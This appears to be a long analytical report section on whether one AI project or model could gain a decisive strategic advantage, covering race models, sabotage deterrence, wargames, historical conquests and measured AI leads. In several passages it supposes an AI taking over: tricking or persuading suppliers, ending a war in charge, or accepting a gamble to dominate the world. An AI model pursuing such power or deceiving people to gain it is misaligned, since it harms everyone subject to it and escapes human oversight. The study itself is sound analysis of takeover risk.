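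Selling its AI can widen or narrow a company's lead. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which a company's better AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips and data, which improve the AI further. But customers and competitors can learn from a product they can use. Suppose a secretive company doubles its capability every two months and keeps its rivals three months behind, which makes it 2.8 times as capable as they are. If it sells its AI and spends the money on chips, it might double every month. It would then be 4 times as capable as its rivals if they followed two months behind, but only twice as capable if they followed one month behind. So whether selling widens the company's lead depends on how quickly others can copy its AI.

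Kokotajlo considered the possibility that weaker projects would share their research and shut the leader out. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends heavily on a few gifted people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be another project that could gain a DSA. Step 1 may therefore still hold, but the winner would be whoever formed the best alliance.

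Step 1 is therefore a result that a model of many actors may or may not produce, so it can't be assumed in order to avoid building one. Suppose the chance of a software explosion is 50 percent and nobody can gain a DSA without one. If the leader has a 40 percent chance of keeping its lead through the explosion, then the probability p that somebody gains a DSA is 20 percent. If better security raises the chance of keeping the lead to 80 percent, p doubles to 40 percent, although the technology hasn't changed. A government that protects its companies from theft could make a single winner more likely, even if it only meant to keep dangerous AI away from criminals.

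The irrelevance argument would hold if growth became fast enough. If capability doubled every day, a leader one week ahead would be 128 times as capable as the follower, and no spy or ally could act in time. But this describes only the last stage of the race, if growth ever gets that fast. The leader would have to enter that stage a week ahead, and in the slower months before it, rivals would still have time to copy, steal or buy what the leader has, or to band together.

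## Game-theoretic models of races for a decisive advantage

How much risk a project takes to get ahead depends partly on what its rivals are doing. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each actor's best choice depends on what the others choose, and researchers have applied it to races for powerful AI since at least 2013. In their models, whoever finishes first usually wins all or most of the prize. The researchers therefore start from something close to step 1 of the irrelevance argument, that some actor will gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), and ask whether the race still affects the outcome.

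### How competition makes the winner careless

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

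score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If µ is large, differences in skill decide the race and cutting corners gains little. If µ is small, a weak team can win by being reckless.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

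Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. This is easiest to follow when all teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5, its only rival's is 1.1, and their enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1, and the rival could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.1. The rival's AI would then probably cause a disaster, but the rival prefers a small chance of success to losing, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can rule this out only by cutting its safety to 0.4, because the rival would then have to give up all precautions just to draw level. So the leader wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

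The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. With n teams, and with 1 as the highest possible safety level, they choose as follows:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = µ/(e × n).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(e × n − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

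The first formula comes from weighing a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the expected gain, ε × s × e/µ, equals the expected loss, ε/n.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall probability of disaster. When everyone knows everything and µ is at least as large as e, it is

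1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ)

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, this is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42 percent. The paper plots the risk for two and five teams at enmities of 1 and 0.5, and its formulas give these values when µ is 2:

| | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
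| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes a disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

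Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. In 2013 they thought this ignorance was close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The assumption is less accurate for companies that can test each other's released products.

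In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if nobody had cut corners. Competition changes only how careful the winner is. Someone who correctly predicted the winner would still need to know about the losing teams to estimate the chance of a disaster.

In the model, close rivals make the leader careless. Copying and theft keep rivals close, which is why some hope they will prevent a DSA. A policy of spreading technology could therefore increase the risk of a disaster while reducing the chance of a single winner.

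The percentages depend on e and µ, which nobody has measured, so they are not forecasts. Raising µ from 2 to 4, for example, cuts the 42 percent to 23 percent. The model also assumes that total safety is achievable and that teams know the risks they are taking. It does show that these assumptions are enough to produce a dangerous race, even among teams that all want to avoid disaster.

### Races that last many rounds

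*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race as a series of rounds in which teams can earn money before anyone finishes. The 2020 journal version calls the final prize "domain supremacy", meaning leadership of some field through AI. This is less than world domination, but the prize in the model can be set as large as one likes.

In each round, a safe team pays for precautions, while an unsafe team saves the money and works faster. An unsafe team may be caught and earn nothing that round, or it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Some teams are always safe and some always unsafe. Conditional teams start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. The population has 100 teams, which race in pairs and tend to imitate teams that earn more.

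The results depend mainly on whether the final prize is near or distant. When it is near, it outweighs everything that teams earn along the way. Suppose two safe teams share the prize and average 1 each per round, while unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast but have a 60 percent chance of a disaster in which they lose everything. Two unsafe teams then average 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 each. An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so it averages 1.2 and the safe team gets nothing. A team therefore earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so unsafe teams take over and everyone averages 0.6 instead of 1.

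If unsafe teams are k times as fast, this dilemma arises when the probability of disaster lies between

1 − 1/k and 1 − 1/(3k)

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the range is a disaster probability of 33 to 78 percent. Within this range, regulation that enforces safety helps everyone. Above it, disasters are so likely that teams learn to be safe without regulation. Below it, even two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones, so regulation would sacrifice benefits. Conditional teams don't change these limits. When more than two teams race, the upper limit rises, because it is more likely that at least one team will be unsafe and win.

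When the prize is distant, earnings in each round matter more than finishing first, and regulation can make teams too cautious. With the paper's values for costs and earnings, if inspectors catch unsafe teams half the time, safe behavior spreads even when a disaster is impossible. But two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones as long as the risk of disaster is below a third. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

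That advice would be reckless if a disaster could kill people outside the race. The model measures welfare by the teams' average earnings, and a disaster takes away only what they have won. Han and colleagues found the same limits for a near prize when several racers share the loss, but a catastrophe for everyone would justify regulation at a far lower risk than 33 percent. Imitation is also a questionable assumption for a race to a DSA, because somebody wins that race only once and teams can learn only from earlier, smaller races to release products.

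The two cases still bear on the irrelevance argument, because rivals in the model push each other into danger when the prize is near and goes to one winner, while safety spreads more easily when the prize is distant. *To Regulate or Not* refers to the Thomas theorem, a principle from sociology that a belief can have real consequences whether or not it is true. If companies believe that the first to finish will dominate, they may race even if that belief is false.

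### When some teams have more connections

In these simulations, every team can race against every other, but real companies have different numbers of competitors and partners. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) therefore puts the same game on networks in which teams race against and imitate only their neighbors.

On a square grid, where each team has four neighbors, almost nothing changed. On a scale-free network, where most teams have few connections and a few hubs have very many, unsafe development became much less common. When the prize was near, regulation was still necessary, but over a smaller part of the range.

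A likely reason is that neighbors copy a successful hub, which changes the hub's own payoff. In the earlier example, an unsafe hub earns 12 per round when its ten neighbors are safe, but only 6 once they have all copied it. A safe hub whose neighbors have copied it earns 10.

This benefit depends on hubs keeping their winnings from every race they enter. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's earnings by its number of connections, the results were much like those on the grid. Unequal networks also sometimes sustained unsafe development where safety would have been better for everyone, when the prize would take a long time to win.

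Regulators could target hubs, the best-connected teams. Cimpeanu and colleagues modeled this by making these teams permanently safe, one after another. When the prize was near, converting the hubs sharply increased safety, and converting less connected teams afterwards added little. When the prize was distant, converting the single largest hub in a population of 1,000 was usually enough to make everyone safe, including in cases where this held back useful innovation.

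There are only a handful of leading AI companies, far fewer than a population of 1,000, so we shouldn't expect one cautious company to make the rest cautious. The more general finding is that the same teams with the same incentives can be safe or unsafe depending on who competes with whom.

### Sabotaging the leader

Teams in these models can respond to a rival only by taking more or less risk themselves, but states can also attack the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state whose rival was about to build superintelligence would disable the project before completion, because the rival might use the superintelligence to dominate everyone or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A state that expects its project to be disabled would therefore have little reason to bid for dominance.

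Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. They describe a series of increasingly severe steps, in which a state begins by spying on the project. It might then use hackers or blackmailed insiders to corrupt the training, so that the finished AI performs poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, missile strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

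If this works, step 1 is false because governments take the possibility of dominance seriously. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival dominated it. Attacking the rival's project would have an 80 percent chance of stopping it, and the attacker would lose 10 to retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if the state thinks the project has more than a 12.5 percent chance of achieving dominance. A government that puts the chance at 5 percent would not attack, so the project could go ahead.

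Developers could try to avoid sabotage by putting data centers deep underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that construction could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and rivals could attack during construction or threaten other targets.

The possibility that a country hides its project is harder to answer. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, describes a country that keeps its project secret, or makes token concessions once others discover it and uses the extra months to finish. Foreign governments first inspected the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program two years after a defector revealed it. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think that spying on most AI companies requires only one undiscovered flaw in a phone or a workplace messaging program.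 The post also expresses doubt that a country could conceal a large military buildup.

A faster project is also less likely to be stopped by rivals. If rivals have a 20 percent chance each month of finding and disabling a project, a 12-month project has a 7 percent chance of escaping them, and a two-month project has a 64 percent chance.

Deterrence could also fail through mistaken attacks. There is no agreed definition of a bid for dominance in AI, so it is harder to recognize than a nuclear strike, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage if any single rival considers a project too dangerous. If each of five rivals has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a harmless project and attacking it, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals agree in advance on what each level of attack means, build data centers far from cities,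 and let each other inspect them.

Inspections may lead competitors to take more risks by showing them how close they are, a problem that *Racing to the Precipice* helps to identify. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would report only whether a site complies with the rules. If these inspectors worked, they could reassure rivals without revealing anyone's capabilities.

The historical evidence for MAIM is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and China built a bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm, however, did damage Iran's nuclear facilities. States have sometimes been willing to sabotage a dangerous project, but neither a would-be winner nor its rivals could count on that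 happening.

### How people play the race

Mathematical models of races leave out bargaining, deception and politics. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that includes them. Four teams usually represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research effort among branches of AI and chooses up to two other actions, such as making a treaty or stealing a rival's technology. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and a human facilitator decides what happens. The game tracks each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. Players can win individually or all lose together.

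The paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so several winners emerged. Companies assured governments that they cared about safety while often giving it low priority internally. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Stealing models or research secrets was among the most common events. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between competitors, but agreements were hard to reach and players often deceived each other.

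The military attacks support the claim that losers won't wait passively. They also suggest that the threat of attack doesn't reliably prevent a race, because in these games the other side had raced anyway.

The ties are weaker evidence against a single winner because the game moves in turns, so two teams that finish in the same turn count as equal even if one would have been weeks ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge several sources of bias. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions, and wrote the paper. They filled in their documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, so players may have acted out scenarios they already knew.

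In a controlled experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it built up a risk for the person who chose it. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

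People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. They were more careful when they were ahead. Their attitudes to risk mattered less than how the race was going. These patterns match the theory fairly well. In *Racing to the Precipice*, weak teams take more risks when they know their own capability, and a leader with a large lead takes fewer. But the experimental findings come from exploratory analyses, and the participants had much less at stake than a government or an AI company would.

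### If the race is too short for strategy

Someone who accepts step 2, that the winner will move too quickly for others to matter, can object that all these models assume a race slow enough for strategy to matter. The objection works against some of them, because imitation requires many rounds and sabotage requires time to discover the project and reach it. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in an afternoon, neither would help much once that transition had begun.

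The prospect of one AI winning quickly doesn't make *Racing to the Precipice* irrelevant. In its model, teams choose their precautions before the first powerful AI exists, and the equations are the same whether that AI then takes over in a decade or an hour. The teams need only know that they are competing while they can still decide how careful to be. A fast takeoff could even make the race worse. If losing means permanent subjection, teams may dread a rival's victory more, which raises e (the enmity between teams) and so makes an AI disaster more likely.

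In the model, the race is unimportant when the leader's lead in capability is at least as large as the enmity, e. The leader can then choose total safety, and its rivals have no effect on it. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, this happens 25 percent of the time with two teams and 3 percent of the time with five. The irrelevance argument holds only if the real leader is in that position, which depends on how many competitors there are and how much they could gain by cutting corners.

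These models would not apply to a project that won before anyone thought of competing with it. Such a surprise is now hard to imagine for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some of the world's most powerful companies are already financing projects to build it, so the eventual winner will probably have considered its rivals when deciding how careful to be.

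## Historical conquests and today's measured AI leads

*Racing to the Precipice* can't show how far ahead a real leader would have to be before its rivals could no longer affect the outcome. In a few historical cases, a small or technologically advanced group overpowered a much larger one or tried to keep a technology to itself. Several organizations now measure how far ahead the leading AI developers are.

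### A few hundred Spaniards and their allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and his 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. A commenter on Grace's reading-group post cited these conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and argued that they couldn't both be flukes.

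The Spaniards were far ahead of the Aztecs and Incas in technology. They had steel swords, horses and guns, while neither empire made iron, which people in much of Europe and Asia had used for more than two thousand years. Even so, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He recovered in Tlaxcala, a neighboring state at war with the Aztecs. When he besieged the capital the next year, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of local allies. Smallpox had already killed many of the defenders, including an emperor.

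Pizarro arrived as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his half-brother. An epidemic may have caused that war by killing the previous emperor. Some of the losing side, and several peoples under Inca rule, helped the Spaniards. The conquest continued after Pizarro captured Atahualpa. An Inca army besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536, and an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

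Kokotajlo, who joined the discussion years later, accepts that the Spaniards had local help but expects an AI to have it too. In his example, an AI advises one side in a world war and is somehow in charge when the war ends. This is a good answer to the claim that a takeover would need an army of robots. But it makes it harder to defend the argument that system-level modeling is irrelevant, because the AI's chances would depend on divisions among people. Similarly, no one in 1519 could have predicted the outcome of the Spanish conquest from Spanish weapons alone, without knowing about Tlaxcala, which allied with the Spaniards against the Aztecs.

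Cortés and Pizarro are famous because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men and weapons similar to theirs, and only four of the men reached Mexico. Anyone who estimates the value of a technological lead from Cortés's and Pizarro's conquests alone will overestimate it.

### Four years with the only bomb

*Situational Awareness* claims that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for about four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, but in 1946 it had only around ten bombs. An AI project that invented a powerful weapon might also need months or years to produce enough of it.

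In 1946 the United States tried to use its nuclear lead to secure a permanent arrangement. It proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology everywhere. Another commenter in Grace's reading group says that the Soviet Union refused because communist countries would have been outvoted in the United Nations. The Soviet government apparently preferred going without a bomb for a few more years to giving up building one.

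American restraint is weak evidence about what an AI would do with a similar lead. One participant in the same discussion thought the United States would probably have declined a gamble with a 50 percent chance of dominating the world and a 50 percent chance of being destroyed. He thought an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

The atomic bomb is also an imperfect guide to how long a lead in AI would last. A thief with enough computers could run a stolen AI model immediately, while the Soviet Union had to build reactors before it could use what its spies had learned. The thief would have the leader's current AI but might not be able to develop the next one.

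Bostrom drew on nuclear and space projects for his estimate that leaders are usually a few months to a few years ahead. The dates of four Cold War races fit that range or fall slightly below it:

| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
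| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |

The length of each gap depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 used a less powerful design than the American one, and the Soviet Union didn't test a comparable design until November 1955, three years after the United States. The first Soviet cosmonaut orbited the Earth, but the first American in space only went up and came back down. The United States didn't put an astronaut into orbit until ten months after the Soviet flight.

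None of these leads allowed one side to dominate the world. Both sides were superpowers that could spend a large share of their national income on catching up. A small company might never catch up with a much richer rival, and if a technology improved itself, rivals might not have time to catch up.

### Thirty years ahead in the industrial era

Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home. From the early 18th century, its laws barred skilled workers from taking their trades abroad, and later laws banned the export of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789, having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island. Britain lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

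Kokotajlo, in his post for AI Impacts, cites Britain as a country that tried to hoard its innovations and failed. He argues that an AI project could do better because a whole economy leaks much more than one project. This is plausible because a company can watch a few hundred researchers more closely than Britain could watch every mill worker. But British secrecy may not have failed as completely as he suggests. England's first successful water-powered cotton mill opened in 1771, 19 years before Samuel Slater's in the United States.

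Kokotajlo bases his claim that a 30-year lead would have been decisive on a comparison of armies across time. He uses Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90 percent of the time. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. One of his examples is Germany in 1939 against the whole world in about 1910.

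He supports this by pointing to how quickly weapons became obsolete. The best fleets of 1850 were outdated by 1860, and he thinks a single ship of a new type could often have defeated all the older ships combined. He says a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. Small, technologically advanced countries also conquered much larger ones during the colonial period.

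The problem with the German example is that armies depend on the economy around them. Germany in 1939 relied on imports that the world of 1910 could not have supplied enough of. Its tanks would have beaten anything they met, but they might have run out of fuel before conquering western Europe. Germany could perhaps have seized enough factories in time, or spent a few years adapting its industry before attacking, but none of this can be tested.

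When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the serious weapons there dated from the war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s. American forces quickly overthrew the Taliban government, but the Taliban returned to power 20 years later. Despite its large technological lead, the United States did not gain lasting control of even one poor country. An attacker with fewer scruples or a different goal might have done better with the same lead, which is another reason why the number of years by which one side's technology leads is a poor measure of its power.

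An AI project would face a similar problem. It might design weapons or factories decades ahead of their time but still need chips, electricity and materials from companies that had made no such advance. If it could persuade or trick those companies into cooperating, it might not need to own them. Its advantage would then depend on how suppliers and governments reacted to it.

No great power was ever 30 years ahead of all the others. Kokotajlo acknowledges that there were always at least a few leading countries, which kept each other in check. He thinks any great power of 1910 could have conquered most of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't resisted. The history he relies on therefore supports the idea that a big enough lead would be decisive, but it also shows that rivals prevented anyone from getting one.

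### How far behind the followers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues also used, combines results from more than 50 tests of AI models into one score. In July 2026, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI used it to calculate how long each top-scoring model had kept the lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. They kept it for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days.

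These figures understate how long companies lead, because a company's new model can overtake its own previous one. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and kept it for 96 days, until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98. OpenAI therefore led for more than six months. Globaia, an undated dashboard that uses Epoch's data, shows the record passing from one laboratory to another 12 times since March 2023, or roughly once every three or four months.

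Lee's count can also exaggerate the significance of changes in the lead, because it treats any increase in the estimated score as a new record. In Epoch's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the first rival model to score higher, with 158.3 in May, 12 weeks later. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, and the margins of error for both models are several points wide. The nearest public rival was therefore probably two or three months behind in the spring of 2026.

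Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were further behind developers of closed models, whose owners control who uses them. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best open model on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier closed models. They recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled test results, and counted the open model as having caught up with a closed model if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. By this measure, open models were four months behind on average, compared with three months in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025.

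The gap grows to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. The six-month figure seems closer to the truth. Edwards and Emberson found an average difference of 8 points between the best open and closed models. According to Epoch AI, the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes a little over six months.

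Later measurements of particular skills show longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, put the best open model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity in October 2026. In September it had found a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test with questions about assembling IKEA furniture. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from a previous six to ten months.

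Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. According to Epoch, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in October at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls, immature Chinese chips and measures against copying.

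A small percentage gap in scores can be a long gap in time. In Epoch's table, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, 5 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher than that six months earlier. Percentages on this index mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. The time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level is easier to interpret.

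The last column below compares these delays with Kokotajlo's 30 years. It shows how many times faster technology would have to advance than it did in the industrial era for each lead to be worth 30 industrial-era years, assuming the delay doesn't change as progress speeds up.

| Lead | Length | Speedup needed |
|---|---|---|
| Record-holding model over the next one, median | 7 weeks | About 220 times |
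| GPT-5.4 Pro over the first rival model to pass it | 12 weeks | 130 times |
| Closed models over open models | 4 to 6 months | 60 to 90 times |
| American models over Chinese models, average | 7 months | About 50 times |

Kokotajlo considered a speedup of 10 to 100 times. By his rule, the company leads in the table would be too short to be decisive even at the top of that range, while the American lead over China would become decisive about halfway up. A country might therefore gain a DSA over its foreign rivals while its own companies were still close together, but its government would have to control those companies or persuade them to act together. The rule is too uncertain for the exact numbers to matter, but it doesn't support the idea that the leading company already has a large enough lead.

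### What public scores leave out

These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. Edwards and Emberson warn that the true gap between closed and open models may be larger than measured, because leading companies sometimes keep their best models private for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. They add that open models do worse on tests whose questions are secret, possibly because the models' developers focus too heavily on improving scores on public tests.

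Delays in release can make the wrong company look like the leader. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while another finishes an equally good model in March and releases it immediately. The index will show the second company a month ahead, although it was really two months behind. Outsiders can't correct for this unless they know when each model was finished.

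A company can also let a few customers use a model that it withholds from everyone else. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its public release. This model and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity skill that the AISI had seen since it began testing. A group with early access to such a model could gain an advantage over everyone else even if leading companies' public scores were close.

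Restricted access can also help people defend themselves. The AISI describes the delay before open models catch up as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. If the delay is four to seven months, a skill that first appeared in a closed model in April would reach open models between August and November. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't take it back or reliably prevent misuse.

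Some attackers won't need the best model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A company with the world's best AI could therefore still face many attackers using AI that was half a year old. Their success would depend partly on how quickly software companies delivered updates and users installed them.

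The index also doesn't measure power. Epoch AI designed it so that a 10-point improvement should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not increase in proportion to the score. For example, a modest lead in skill could make a large difference to what an attacker can achieve. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any step does. An AI that completes each step 90 percent of the time succeeds in 12 percent of attacks, while one that completes each step 98 percent of the time succeeds in 67 percent.

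Even an extremely capable AI may give nobody a DSA if many people control copies of it. Grace points out that this is the usual outcome for new technologies. If a company sells its best model to thousands of businesses and several governments, we can learn little from the model's high score about how much of its power the company could use against them.

### Whether AI is already helping the leaders pull away

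Leading companies use their own AI to develop its successors, and a company whose AI greatly speeds up research could pull away from rivals without releasing anything. Anthropic reports that AI writes over 80 percent of its code. This doesn't mean its research is five times as fast, because coding is only part of the work and engineers may now produce more code for the same result.

Outsiders have found some signs of the same trend. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa of Epoch AI studied contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They found that contributors completed changes that would take very high effort on about 2 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8 percent a year later. This suggests that AI is helping people do more, but the study covers one software product and doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI discovers better ways to train models.

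We can't tell from either figure whether leads are growing, because AI may be speeding up every leading company's research equally. To estimate whether one company is pulling away, we would need comparable measurements of research speed from several companies, including their work on unreleased models. Companies have commercial reasons to keep this information secret, and a company that was pulling away might have the strongest reasons.

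### Why short leads might not stay short

In the growth models, a short delay can become decisive if progress accelerates. According to Epoch AI, annual progress on its index nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 points to about 15. A follower seven months behind now trails by almost 9 points, compared with less than 5 at the old rate.

The delay also depends on what followers can learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. Chinese developers can train their models on the output of American ones (distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already proved, buy similar training material for less, smuggle chips or steal secrets.

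Copying may help explain why a large advantage in resources has produced such a small lead in time. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, but that China's best models are only about six and a half months behind. China's own researchers and efficient training methods also contribute.

If American companies kept their best models private, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk considers a scenario in which American laboratories continue their research but hold back each new model for an extra six months of safety tests. The gap between public models might not shrink much, because Chinese developers would also have to wait six more months to learn from each American model. The gap between the models each side had built might even widen. The same could happen if companies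 withheld models to keep their methods secret. The leads of recent years have been short while companies regularly sold access to their strongest models, and they may stop doing so just as AI becomes capable enough to do most of the research.

Governments don't seem to know how large a lead they need. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States should be before it could safely slow down. Several wanted a bigger lead, but nobody could say clearly how big. Qian thinks the desired lead depends more on how threatening China seems than on test scores. If so, a growing lead may not reassure the United States enough to slow down, and it would give China more reason to fear falling permanently behind.

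## Experiments and incidents: whether a dominant AI would act as one

The measurements of AI leads treat each model as one competitor, although developers run many copies of a model at once. All copies share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. But each copy has its own context, the instructions and text it is working with, and gets no information from other copies' contexts unless they communicate.

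If one model came to dominate the world, it would probably do so as many copies. Step 3 of the irrelevance argument, that the outcome then depends only on the winner's goals, assumes these copies would act together on one set of goals. Nobody can test this assumption on a superintelligence, but researchers have begun to test groups of existing models.

### Conventions among identical copies

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied groups of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five encounters, but the researchers never told it that it belonged to a group.

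With each of the four models tested, the whole group of copies came to use a single letter. Groups of 200 copies agreed about as quickly as groups of 24. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models whose individual copies had no preference at the start.

A simpler version with only the letters Q and M shows that the bias came from how copies responded to failure. Copies of Llama 3.1 with no history picked M 50.8 percent of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. By their third encounter, they picked it 56 percent of the time. A copy that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, picked M next 85 percent of the time. If the letters were interchangeable, a copy with the mirror-image history would have picked Q 85 percent of the time, but it did so only 45 percent of the time. Testing copies before they had met anyone would not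 have revealed the bias.

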